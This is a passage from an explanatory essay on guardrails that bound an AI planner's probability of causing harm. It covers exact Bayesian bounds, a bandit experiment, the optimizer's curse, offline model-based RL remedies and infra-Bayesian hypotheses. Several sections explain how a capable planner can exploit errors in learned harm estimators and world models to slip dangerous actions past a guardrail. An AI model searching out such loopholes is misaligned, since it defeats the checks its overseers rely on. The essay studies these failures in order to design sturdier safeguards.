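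Interpretations can behave like the two pipe models. Say the operators plan to flush the mains, which will leave some cellars damp. This is harm under a broad reading of "endanger" but not under a narrow one. If the two readings agree on every case people have labelled so far, those labels leave their relative weights unchanged, and a worst-case guardrail blocks the flushing until someone labels a case like it. This is fairly easy to fix, because asking a person about damp cellars is much safer than testing the pipes at 9 bar. But a planner that proposes many unusual actions will raise many such questions.

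### Loopholes in an approximate estimator

The paper's last open problem is the one most directly about the planner. A neural network that estimates the bound will make mistakes, and the planner may learn to find them. Suppose the network seriously underestimates the harm of one action in a million. A test on 10,000 randomly chosen actions would probably include none of these, but a planner that searches a billion actions would have about a thousand of them to choose from. If dangerous shortcuts tend to score well, the planner will tend to choose those actions.

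An estimator is also least reliable for unusual actions. The probability of harm given a premise is the probability of the premise and harm together, divided by the probability of the premise. If both numbers are around one in a billion and the network's errors are about as large, the estimated ratio could be anywhere between 0 and 1. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* therefore suggests that the guardrail also reject questions whose premise is very improbable, or pass them on to humans, especially if harm could result. This closes some loopholes but increases over-caution, and it works only if the network can identify improbable premises.

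Bengio and colleagues ask how to correct conservatively for such errors but do not give a method. One could lower the threshold by a safety margin. For instance, if the network's estimate is never more than 0.02 below the exact bound, lowering the threshold from 0.06 to 0.04 preserves the guarantee. But the margin has to hold for every action the planner might find, and testing a sample of actions cannot establish that.

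## The exploding bandit: a test of four guardrails

A *bandit* is a standard test problem in machine learning, named after the slot machine, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a few actions with unknown average rewards. Bengio and colleagues built a bandit that can explode and used it to compare the guardrails from their theorems with two simpler ones. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio describes such simulations as toy settings in which a computer can do the Bayesian calculations exactly. The experiment therefore tests the bounds without the errors of an approximate posterior.

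### How the bandit works

Each episode has ten actions, and each action has a random subset of ten features, drawn at the start of the episode. The agent can see which features each action has, but it cannot see the random vector of ten zeros and ones that determines which features are worth a point. An action's average reward is the number of its features that are worth a point. Each actual reward is that average plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

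Each of the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible hidden vectors is a world model with a prior weight of 1/1,024. After every reward, the agent updates all the weights by Bayes' rule. Because actions share features, a reward from one action is also evidence about others.

The agent favours actions with a high expected reward but does not always take the best one. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(r/2), where r is the action's expected reward under the posterior. If one action's expected reward is 2 points higher than another's, the agent is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it.

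An episode lasts at most 25 steps. If any single reward exceeds a threshold E, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, which Bengio and colleagues count as a death. They set E to the expected value of the highest average reward among the ten actions. If E is the same in every episode, it is about 4.12. The probability of an explosion is then 0.017 for an action with an average reward of 2, 0.13 for an average of 3, 0.45 for 4 and 0.81 for 5. Actions with higher average rewards are more likely to cause an explosion, which imitates a company whose pursuit of profit conflicts with safety.

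### The four guardrails

Before each step, a guardrail estimates the harm probability of each of the ten actions and forbids those above a threshold C. If it forbids all ten, the episode ends. The guardrails differ only in the estimate they use. Three apply rules already compared on the waterworks: the posterior average, the largest product and the credible set. The fourth, the *cheating* guardrail, uses the harm probability under the true vector, which no real system would know.

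The bandit violates the assumptions behind the largest-product guardrail. The agent changes its behaviour as it learns, so the data are not independent draws from one distribution. Some vectors can also make identical predictions. For instance, if two features always occur together in an episode's ten actions, the agent cannot tell from the rewards which of the two is worth a point.

### Deaths and rewards

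Bengio and colleagues averaged deaths and rewards over 10,000 episodes. The standard error of a death rate is therefore at most 0.005, so chance is not a serious worry.

Even the cheating guardrail allowed many deaths at C = 0.1, although it allowed almost none at sufficiently small thresholds. The threshold applies to each step separately, so the risk accumulates over an episode. If every action had a harm probability of exactly 0.1, the probability of dying within 25 steps would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93. The bandit's actual risk should be well below this ceiling. If E is 4.12, for example, no action has a harm probability between 0.017 and 0.13, so the riskiest actions that pass have a probability of 0.017. If the bandit takes one of these at every step, its probability of dying is about 0.35. To keep the risk for a whole episode below 5%, C would have to be about 0.002.

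The posterior average also prevented all deaths at small thresholds. At larger ones the agent died often, and it generally earned less than with the cheating guardrail.

Results for the credible-set guardrail depended strongly on α. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and deaths were frequent. Reward rose with risk up to a point, but at C = 0.1 it began to fall at high α because the agent often died too early to collect much. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, even at larger thresholds, so deaths and rewards were both low. Deaths were low partly because episodes ended early when no action was left. At middle values of α, the guardrail performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse.

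The largest-product guardrail was about as cautious as the credible-set guardrail with a low α.

### The price of a 95% guarantee

With equal priors of 1/1,024, the theorem gives a 95% guarantee only if α is below 0.05/1,024, or about 4.9 × 10⁻⁵. It gives no guarantee if α is above 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A middling value such as 0.1 is about 2,000 times too large for the 95% guarantee. So the theorem applies only when the guardrail is extremely conservative, and the settings that let the agent earn a reasonable reward presumably had no guarantee.

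The source of this caution is visible at the first step of an episode, when all 1,024 vectors still have equal weight. With α below 4.9 × 10⁻⁵, they are all in the credible set. One of them makes every feature worth a point, so the worst case for an action depends only on how many features it has.

| Features of the action | Posterior average | Worst case over all vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 |
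| 2 | 0.005 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 0.023 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.068 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.81 |

At C = 0.1, the posterior average allows actions with up to four features, while the worst case allows only those with up to two. A typical action has five features. In about 57% of episodes, the worst-case guardrail therefore forbids all ten actions, which ends the episode before the first action. This happens in fewer than 1% of episodes with the posterior average.

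In the remaining episodes, the agent must start with an action that has at most two features, and that action's rewards give no information about the features it lacks. An action stays blocked as long as three or more of its features are untested, however long the agent plays. The waterworks example has the same problem at 9 bar, but here another permitted action may test the missing features.

Learning about a tested feature is also slow. Suppose only two vectors remain, and they differ on one feature. For an action with that feature, their predicted average rewards are 1 point apart, so each trial adds an average of 0.5 nats of evidence for the true vector. At α = 4.9 × 10⁻⁵, removing the false vector from the credible set takes about 20 trials, which is most of an episode. At α = 0.1, it takes four or five. Longer episodes would probably make the guaranteed guardrail look somewhat better.

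The same arithmetic explains why the largest-product guardrail is cautious. At the start of a bandit episode, no vector outranks the others in weight as model A did in the waterworks example, so the largest product comes from the vector that predicts the most harm, and the estimate equals the worst case over the whole list. Later, a vector with a weight of 0.01 and a harm probability of 0.81 still has a larger product (0.0081) than one with a weight of 0.90 and a harm probability of 0.0009 (0.00081).

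### How tight the bound is

Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the credible-set estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability. In this test, the agent chose actions uniformly at random for 10,000 episodes, with no rejections and no deaths. The theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α, which is 0.95 at α = 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ and negative when α is above 0.001. At larger values of α, the measured frequency was far higher than this guaranteed minimum.

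When Bengio and colleagues looked separately at actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the harm. The good overall frequency came from less dangerous actions, so it doesn't show that the theorem is needlessly strict or that a larger α would be safe in practice.

A calculation for the first step shows how both results can be true. When all vectors have equal weight, the credible set contains at most 1/α of them, so only two when α = 0.5, and an arbitrary tie-break decides which. Suppose the tie-break is random and an action has five features, four of which are worth a point, so that its true harm probability is 0.45. A random vector gives this action an average reward of 4 or more with a probability of only 6/32, so both vectors underestimate the harm about 66% of the time. If only one of the five features is worth a point, the true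 harm probability is 0.0009, and at least one vector gives an estimate that high or higher more than 99.9% of the time. With so few vectors, the highest estimate is usually close to what would fit a typical action, which is too high for safe actions and too low for dangerous ones.

This finding seems more important for safety than the overall frequency. In this bandit, the dangerous actions are those with a high average reward, so an agent that seeks reward will try them more often than one that acts at random. The actions that the guardrail allows include those whose harm it underestimates. A success rate measured on random actions is therefore a poor guide to how the guardrail would handle the actions a planner would submit. If α is small enough for the theorem to apply, the guarantee holds despite this selection, because it covers all actions at once.

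### What the bandit cannot test

The true vector is always among the 1,024 candidates, so the experiment cannot show what happens under misspecification. A small change could break the bound. For example, the noise could have a standard deviation of 2 while every world model still assumed 1. An action with two features, each worth one point, would then explode with a probability of about 0.14, but no candidate vector gives a probability above 0.017. Lowering α would not help, because the guardrail would already be using the highest estimate available.

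The models also share the correct assumption that each feature of an untried action adds either 0 or 1 to the average reward, whatever the other features are. This puts the same limit in every model on how dangerous an action can be, even one made up entirely of untested features. Real actions far from the data have no such limit. Two ingredients may each be harmless but explode when mixed, and the bandit includes no interactions of this kind.

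Harm is also unusually easy to learn about. An explosion is a very high reward, so every harmless step gives the agent evidence about the danger, and the record of rewards is never wrong. A waterworks would be in the same position if it could learn how strong its pipes were from each reading at 5 bar.

The exact posterior is feasible to compute because the problem is small. With 30 features instead of ten, it would cover more than a billion vectors and need updating after every reward. The experiment also has no mentor to demonstrate a safe action when the guardrail forbids every action. Bengio and colleagues published their code, which should make larger or less favourable versions fairly easy to run, but none seems to have appeared.

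Finally, the agent is a weak planner. If one action has an expected reward of 5 and the other nine have 2, it picks the best one only about a third of the time. It does not look ahead, and it has only ten actions to choose from. The guardrail checks all ten before the agent chooses, and the agent never searches for an action whose harm the guardrail underestimates. Some such actions still get through when α is large, but the experiment does not show how many more a planner would find if it searched a large space of actions and had learned where the estimates are too low.

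## Planners that exploit errors in learned world models

The agent in the bandit chose from ten actions, and its guardrail calculated every harm probability exactly. A guardrail for a larger system has to use learned estimates, which contain errors, and a capable planner may search through millions of actions. Searching over these estimates adds a bias, even if each estimate is right on average.

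### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each has an independent, normally distributed estimate with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. With ten options, it averages 1.54.

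The options may differ in true value. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the one that is truly best. The estimate for i is at least as high as the estimate for j, and the true value of i is no higher than that of j. So the estimate minus the true value is at least as large for i as for j. This difference averages zero for j, so it averages zero or more for i.

When a planner prefers low estimates, as it does for harm, the estimate it selects tends to be too low rather than too high. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴ as the average maximum of n such estimates, for n up to 100 million. By symmetry, the average minimum is equally far below the truth. In the table, every action has a true harm probability of 0.20, the estimates have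 a standard deviation of 0.04, and the guardrail blocks any action with an estimate above 0.06.

| Actions searched | Standard deviations below the truth | Average lowest estimate | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.138 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.070 | 21% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 0.005 | almost 100% |

Every one of these actions is more than three times as dangerous as the threshold allows, yet about 230 of the million pass.

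The optimizer's curse weakens when the options' true values differ. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, the expected disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54. The original article reported 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. The curse also weakens when the estimates share their errors, because a shared error does not affect which option looks best. But shared errors can still make a guardrail fail. If it underestimates every harm probability by 0.15, all the actions in the example pass, even without any search.

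Smith and Winkler correct for this by combining each estimate with a prior and choosing by the posterior mean. Suppose the true harm probabilities vary around 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The estimates are mostly noise, so the posterior mean moves only a fifth of the way from 0.20 towards the estimate. An estimate of 0.06 becomes 0.172, and the guardrail blocks the action. With the right prior, the expected disappointment is zero however many options there are.

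But Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where these probability distributions are supposed to come from. For an untried action, this is the earlier question of how much prior weight to give the severe pipe model. Like any posterior average, the remedy also doesn't protect a town where an unlikely model is true. Bengio and colleagues' exact worst-case bound avoids the curse because it holds for all actions at once, but an approximation to the bound can reintroduce the curse.

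### Model exploitation

In model-based reinforcement learning, a system learns a world model from data and then searches for a policy that earns a high reward in that model. *Model exploitation* occurs when a policy does well in the model because of the model's errors and does worse in reality. New data may correct these errors if the system can act and collect it. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the system has only a fixed dataset, so the errors remain.

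In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) observed this with simulated walking robots. They trained a policy inside a learned model without any safeguard and regularly tested it in the real simulator. The policy became about as good as some established methods. But for three of the four robots, performance fell quickly after a few hundred policy updates, which suggests that further optimisation was exploiting the model's errors.

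*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a learned model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. The paper proves that this is nearly unavoidable when the planner can vary its policy freely. If a small change to some policy raises its value in the model but lowers it in reality, or the reverse, the model ranks two nearby policies wrongly. If no policy has such a change, the model ranks all policies correctly. The only other case in which a model is not exploitable is a degenerate one where all policies have the same value.

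The theorem covers every reversal, even one between two harmless policies that differ by a trillionth of a point, so it does not show whether a planner will find a harmful reversal. The paper also defines a looser notion of exploitation, with a tolerance ε, and derives a planning horizon within which this kind of exploitation cannot occur.

### Penalising uncertain predictions: MOPO

Two methods from 2020 became the classic remedies. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from every imagined reward:

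penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

The guarantee requires u(s, a) to be an upper bound on the model's error for action a in state s, measured as the distance between the predicted and real distributions of the next state.

1. An error at one step matters only through the future. Its effect on the total is the value of the predicted next state minus the value of the real one, multiplied by the discount factor γ.
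2. This difference is at most the model's error multiplied by the largest possible total reward, which is r_max/(1 − γ).
3. Setting λ = γ r_max/(1 − γ) therefore makes each penalty at least as large as the damage that the error can do. The total penalised reward in the model is then never above the real total reward.

The last statement covers every policy, so it holds however hard a planner searches. Yu and colleagues also prove that the policy with the best penalised reward earns at least as much real reward as any other policy's real reward minus twice the penalties that the other policy would incur in the model. The model should be accurate about the behaviour that produced the data, so the new policy should not be much worse than that behaviour.

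All of this requires u to be valid everywhere, including far from the data. The theoretical penalty is also severe. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, λ is 99, so a u of 0.01 cancels almost all of the maximum reward.

In practice, Yu and colleagues train several neural networks and set u to the largest standard deviation any of them predicts. They acknowledge that this choice has no theoretical guarantee, and they tune λ by hand. The lower bound therefore does not apply to the system they tested.

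That system still worked fairly well. It beat the same method without a penalty on 11 of 12 standard datasets. In another test, the data showed a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" running, and the method had to make it jump as well. It scored about 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best attempt in the data, so it generalised usefully beyond the data. But on one dataset for a hopping robot it scored only 23.7, while the unpenalised version scored 56.0 and plain imitation scored 111.9.

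### Halting where models disagree: MOReL

Kidambi and colleagues' method, MOReL, divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the model's predicted probabilities are guaranteed to be within a distance α of the true ones. Every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which gives a large negative reward forever. HALT resembles the doomed copies in Cohen and Hutter's proof, except that a detector determines which pairs lead to it.

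With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the theorem implies that a policy's value in this pessimistic model can exceed its real value by at most 19,800 × α, plus a term for errors about the starting state. Values range from −100 to 100, so the bound is informative only if α is below about 0.01. Limiting the excess to 10 requires α below about 0.0005.

Nobody can calculate this distance without knowing the true world, so the practical version trains four neural networks on the same data and treats a pair as unknown if any two networks' predictions differ by more than a tuned threshold. MOReL had the best result in 12 of 20 combinations of robot and dataset. The value in the pessimistic model never substantially exceeded the real value, even after long training. On the 12 datasets that Yu and colleagues had used, MOReL's average score was 64.4, compared with 36.6 for MOPO.

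Kidambi and colleagues also prove that no offline method can be close to optimal in the worst case if the best policy needs states and actions missing from the data, so over-caution is partly due to the fixed dataset. *Safe policy improvement*, a stricter approach that Delgrange describes, accepts a new policy only if it is better than the old one under every model consistent with the data. It needs a lot of data and does not scale beyond small problems.

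Later papers build on both remedies. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty for physical robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends imagined trajectories when they enter unfamiliar regions, and shows that this is equivalent to using a HALT state with zero reward.

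### Long trajectories without a penalty

In more recent work, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) question whether the pessimism is necessary. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, they treat an ensemble as a rough posterior and maximise the average reward over its members. Their agent can use its history to work out during deployment which member fits best.

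A two-armed bandit illustrates the averaging agent's advantage. The data cover only the first arm, which gives a reward half the time. A method with a large enough uncertainty penalty always chooses that arm. The averaging agent briefly tries the second arm and then keeps whichever is better, so it loses a little reward if the second arm is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

In larger problems, most earlier methods had kept imagined trajectories short to keep errors from accumulating. Ni and colleagues found that short trajectories cause another problem. After the last imagined step, the system adds an estimate of all later rewards, and that estimate tends to be too high. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate counts for 95% of its full value after five steps but only 8% after 256. Their method therefore imagines 64 to 512 steps and stops early only when the ensemble's disagreement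 becomes unusually large. When it stops early, it applies no penalty and still adds the estimate of later rewards.

Across 33 datasets, the method performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods and set new records on seven. It did best on low-quality data and on medium-quality data with moderate coverage. Explicit pessimism is therefore not necessary for high reward in these benchmarks. However, the benchmarks measure average reward. Briefly trying the unknown arm is harmless in a bandit that only pays out money, but at the waterworks it would mean a day at 9 bar.

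### Ensembles that agree and are wrong

The practical versions of these methods assume that where networks are wrong, their predictions differ or their estimated uncertainty is high. This is often true, as in Ni and colleagues' bandit, where the ensemble's uncertainty was about ten times larger for the untried arm than for the tried one. But a simple calculation shows how this assumption can fail.

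Suppose each member of an ensemble predicts a pipe's leakage as a straight-line function of pressure. Each member is fitted to its own random resample of 1,000 readings, which are spread evenly from 1 to 5 bar and have noise with a standard deviation of 1. The members' predictions then have a standard deviation of about 0.03 at 3 bar and 0.17 at 9 bar, so they disagree about five times as much far from the data.

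With 100,000 readings from the same range, the standard deviation at 9 bar falls to 0.017. A detector like MOReL's with a threshold of 0.1 would probably have classed 9 bar as unknown before and would now class it as known. If the pipe bursts at 8 bar, all the members are still as wrong as they were at the start. Even an exact posterior over straight lines would behave this way, because the model is misspecified, meaning that no straight line describes a pipe that bursts. Neural networks are far more flexible within the range of the data. But many of them, including MOReL's world models, are piecewise linear, so they too continue in straight lines far enough outside that range.

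Approximating the posterior can cause a further error. A neural network has too many weights to calculate the posterior exactly, so a common shortcut treats the uncertainty about each weight as independent of the others. The straight line has only an intercept and a slope, so one can compare the exact and approximate results directly, using 1,000 readings and a flat prior.

| Pressure | Standard deviation, exact posterior | Standard deviation, independent weights |
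|---|---|---|
| 3 bar | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| 9 bar | 0.167 | 0.094 |

The shortcut overstates the uncertainty in the middle of the data and understates it at 9 bar, where it matters for safety. Other approximations make different errors, so this example does not show that every approximate posterior is overconfident far from the data.

Small ensembles also miss unlikely models, as any small sample from the posterior would. Their members usually share an architecture and a dataset, and differ mainly in their random starting points and in the order or selection of the data, so they are not independent draws and can fail together. The survey *Towards Safe World Models*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), warns of such shared failures in systems that use the same data and representations both to predict outcomes and to evaluate actions.

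Disagreement can also come from randomness in the model rather than ignorance. *Second Thoughts* (2026) points out that such randomness makes imagined results differ even for one fixed plan. Its method therefore compares the spread of results between different plans with the spread between repeated runs of the same plan, and uses the planner's proposal selectively. This retained more of the original policy's return than planning at every step. But the comparison uses only the model's own predictions, so it cannot detect an error that makes a bad plan look reliably good.

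These gaps are serious for a guardrail that needs the worst credible model. The guardrail's theorem assumes that the credible set contains the true model, and agreement among a few networks is not evidence that it does.

### Does harder planning make things worse?

The optimizer's curse by itself makes predictions too optimistic but need not make results worse. If the errors are independent noise, choosing the option with the best of a thousand estimates still gives a better result on average than choosing the best of ten. Results get worse only if the errors are systematic, so that the options with the highest estimates are often bad.

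*Goodhart in the Planner* reports experiments in which this happened. Simulated robots planned by generating 256 variations on a policy copied from the data and rating each with a scorer trained on comparisons of pairs of short clips. A "temperature" setting determined how strongly the planner favoured the highest scores. Most of the experiments used the true simulator to predict movements, so that failures came from the scorer. The table shows the true returns.

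| Task | Source of scores | Gentle search | Hard search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | crowd labels | 480 | 262 |
| Half-cheetah | true reward | 884 | 980 |
| Hopper | crowd labels | 468 | 356 |
| Hopper | true reward | 575 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer | 500 simulated labels | 707 | 504 |
| Opening a drawer | 2,000 simulated labels | 899 | 948 |
| Sliding a plate | 500 simulated labels | 950 | 436 |
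| Sliding a plate | 2,000 simulated labels | 977 | 319 |

The hopper did worse under hard search even with the true reward, because it often fell over after the planner's 20-step horizon. In the other tasks, the learned scorer caused the decline.

The clearest failure occurred with human labels. One person labelled 300 pairs of drawer clips and, when they expressed a preference, agreed with the true ranking 97.6% of the time. When the planner searched lightly, the drawer opened in all 20 runs. When it searched harder, the drawer stayed shut in all 20, although the copied policy alone had opened it in all 10 of its runs. Accuracy on held-out labels did not predict this failure, because those labels came from the old data, which did not include the plans the planner ranked highest.

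The paper proves that when such a search picks the best-scoring of N plans, the true gain can be smaller than the apparent gain by up to σ√(N − 1), where σ is the standard deviation of the scorer's error across the proposed plans. With normally distributed scores and 256 plans, the best score is on average 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, while the shortfall can reach 16σ. The choice is therefore certain to be an improvement only if σ is below about 18% of the scores' standard deviation. With a million plans, the limit is about 0.5%. If σ is as large as the scores' standard deviation, no amount of search guarantees an improvement.

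These limits describe the worst possible pattern of errors. The paper shows that, in practice, the true return of the selected plans keeps rising with harder search as long as scores and true returns are positively correlated among the plans the planner currently favours. A planner can measure σ by having a person rank 100 pairs of its proposals, and limit its search accordingly. In the experiments, where the true return supplied the rankings, this method kept 86 to 94% of the copied policy's return on the drawer and plate tasks. It was safer than the other fixes tested, including ensembles, but too cautious where harder search would have helped. It also cannot detect errors that the person ranking the plans shares with the scorer.

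Results on errors in the predicted dynamics are more mixed. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives a bound on the error of an imagined return. The bound can grow with the square of the horizon, so planning twice as far can quadruple the bound. According to *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), deeper search gives errors more chances to change a decision, but only if they are in parts of the state that the decision depends on.

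*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) measured a much smaller effect. Predicted returns exceeded actual returns by about 2.1 at a horizon of 10 steps and about 2.5 at 30. The paper describes some overestimation as expected, given how the model estimates later rewards. It found no evidence that adding a gradient-based optimiser exploited the model more than random sampling did. *Dream-MPC* (2026) also found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on one swing-up task, probably because it planned over a short horizon and replanned at every step.

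More planning can help even when the model is weak. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a robot saw only its starting position and predicted everything after that. It succeeded in 23% of episodes when it planned five steps ahead and in 36% when it planned 30 steps ahead. When it could also observe the result of each step and replan, success with the 30-step horizon rose to 52%. Replanning does not help if the first mistake is irreversible.

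Average returns can also hide errors about rare and dangerous events. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) tested three families of world models on 26 Atari games and found that errors in the predicted return were concentrated at the moments when the player scored or the game ended. In a driving simulator, *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) measured how well a model's imagined states indicated an obstacle ahead. The signal weakened by 57% over 15 imagined steps, and the planner avoided none of the 28 obstacles, though it avoided all of them when it was given their exact coordinates. A guardrail would have had little chance of estimating the collision risk from those imagined states.

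### Better models and broader data

Several of the same studies show the gap narrowing as models and data improve. With four times as many labels, hard search went from harmful to helpful for the drawer but not for the plate. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compared two world models, one with a third of the other's one-step error. A planner's cost estimate was 3% less accurate on the better model's imagined states than on real ones, and 74% less accurate on the worse model's. Training the cost estimate on both real and imagined states reduced the 74% to 11%. In *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* (2026), additional optimisation improved real results mainly where the model predicted a large improvement, so those predictions were at least partly right.

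The range of the data also matters. Yu and colleagues found that their method did much better on varied data from a whole training run than on data from a single policy of medium quality. They suspect that the model generalised poorly from the single policy's data because the actions varied too little. Kidambi and colleagues compared datasets of equal size from an untrained policy and a partly trained one. For the half-cheetah, the return was 2,698 with the untrained policy's data and 6,028 with the partly trained policy's data, which also gave better results for the other three robots.

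There is a good argument that this progress will continue. Whether an action is far from the data depends on the dataset. One town's records contain no example of 9 bar, but the records of ten thousand towns may include hundreds of old mains bursting. A model trained on the larger set might also have learned enough about iron and corrosion to predict cases the records don't cover. On this view, many of the failures above come from small models and narrow data, and a planner would have fewer errors to exploit in a large model of video, robots or software.

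The experiments only partly test this. They varied accuracy, labels and datasets, mostly in simulated robots, games and driving, but did not isolate the effect of size in the largest video models or in language agents. Wang and colleagues warn that realistic generated video can hide errors about cause and effect, so better-looking predictions are weak evidence of safer plans. The planner may also get stronger and search further as the model improves, in which case whether the gap closes depends on which improves faster.

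In *Goodhart in the Planner*, labelling the planner's own trajectories and training the scorer on them helped most. This supplies data in the regions the planner searches. It takes only some computing and labelling time in a simulator, but labelling a pump setting that may burst the main would require running the pumps at that setting.

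## Infra-Bayesianism: guarantees when no hypothesis is exactly true

More accurate calculation would remove many of the errors that planners exploit, but nearly all the bounds described so far, even Bengio and colleagues' exact one, require the true world model to be among the hypotheses. The real world is unlikely to match any hypothesis exactly, and Bayes' rule still produces weights when the true model is missing.

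### The closest model can be the dangerous one

Suppose the observations are independent draws from a distribution q that matches no model on a finite list. On average, each observation changes the log ratio of model i's weight to model j's by KL(q‖p_j) − KL(q‖p_i), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *relative entropy*. The weight therefore moves to the model with the smallest divergence from q. This model predicts the data better than any other on the list, but the divergence covers only actions that occur in the data.

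Take two new models of the waterworks, both slightly wrong:

| | Truth | Smooth model | Brittle model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily alarm probability, up to 5 bar | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| Harm probability at 9 bar | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Relative entropy, nats per day | 0 | 0.000025 | 0.0019 |

If the models start with equal weights, ten years of data at 5 bar typically favour the smooth model by about 1,100 to 1. The brittle model's weight falls to 0.0009, so a credible set with α = 0.005 excludes it. The guardrail then estimates the harm at 9 bar as 0.01 and allows that pressure, although the true figure is 0.80.

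Data from 5 bar did not change the weights of the mild and severe pipe models. In this example, the data remove the model that is nearly right about the danger, because it makes an unrelated error about alarms. Another ten years of data would reduce its weight to less than one in a million.

If the observations are not independent, the posterior may never settle. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) describes a coin that shows one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. A learner who assumes independent tosses with an unknown bias gives heads a probability of 2/3 after 31 tosses, just before 32 tails in a row. After those tails, the estimate has fallen to 0.34, and the next 64 tosses are heads.

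Bayesian inference can go wrong even in ordinary regression. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) applied a standard linear model, which assumes equally noisy data points, to data whose noise varied. As the sample grew, the posterior shifted to models with more and more variables instead of settling on the good simple one. This can happen when a mixture of poor models predicts the data better than any single candidate model.

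Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, and to choose η from the data. With η = 0.5, the original weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 for models A, B and C become 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The method gave encouraging results in their experiments. At the waterworks, however, η = 0.5 would still discard the brittle model, but take twice as long. If two models predict the data equally well, their relative weights stay the same for any η.

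### Is checking realizability as hard as proving safety?

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum draft about Bengio and colleagues' bound, argues that the realizability assumption is circular. According to the draft, checking the assumption for a system with open-ended uses would require verifying that the system's hypotheses describe the world well enough to predict harm, and anyone who could do that would already have solved most of the safety problem.

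The reasoning is not quite circular, because including the right model in a long list takes less knowledge than identifying it. But the objection holds for dangers that nobody has thought to include in the list.

The draft also argues that the bound has no fallback for models that are only approximately right. This seems too strong. Bengio and colleagues' argument from Ville's inequality can be adapted to any model m on the list. With probability at least 1 − δ, its weight always satisfies

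P(m | D) ≥ δ × P(m) × p_m(D) / q(D)

where q(D) is the true probability of the whole record. After ten years, the last factor is typically about 0.91 for the smooth model and 0.0008 for the brittle one. A nearly correct model can therefore stay credible for a long time, although a constant daily error eventually removes it. To protect the town, it must also be roughly right about 9 bar.

One reply to the draft is to use a very broad class of hypotheses, such as all computer programs. In a comment on Gelb's post, Kosoy doubted that any class could be specified and feasibly learned while still containing an exact description of the universe. Another commenter pointed out that hypotheses can be very hard to compute yet easy to tell apart with one well-chosen question. Kosoy replied that such cases are mostly contrived.

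Kosoy and Pathak (2026) note in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that realizability fails when the environment contains agents at least as powerful as the learner. A guardrail may face this problem when it has to predict the effects of a planner more capable than itself.

Good performance in every listed world also doesn't guarantee good performance elsewhere. Suppose every hypothesis treats daily gauge readings as independent, each either high or low. A policy could work well except after 40 readings that alternate exactly, starting with a high one, when it does something disastrous. No hypothesis gives that sequence a probability above about one in a trillion, so the flaw barely affects the policy's expected performance. But a pump with a two-day cycle would trigger it every time. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes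 this kind of failure and shows that with a broader class of hypotheses, the same problem occurs with more complicated patterns.

### Hypotheses about part of the world

The other reply is to stop requiring a hypothesis to describe the world completely. Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, developed *infra-Bayesianism* for this purpose. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions for each action, and it is true if the real distribution is always somewhere in the set, even if that distribution changes from day to day. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa, 2020) gives the example of a sequence too complicated to predict in which every other bit is 0. An agent can learn that pattern without making any claim about the remaining bits.

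The sets come from an older field called *imprecise probability*. The philosopher Isaac Levi called them *credal sets*, and Peter Walley built a general theory around them. (A credible set, by contrast, contains the world models with enough posterior weight.) A credal set must be closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it includes every mixture of its members), but adding the boundary and mixtures to a set does not change any worst case.

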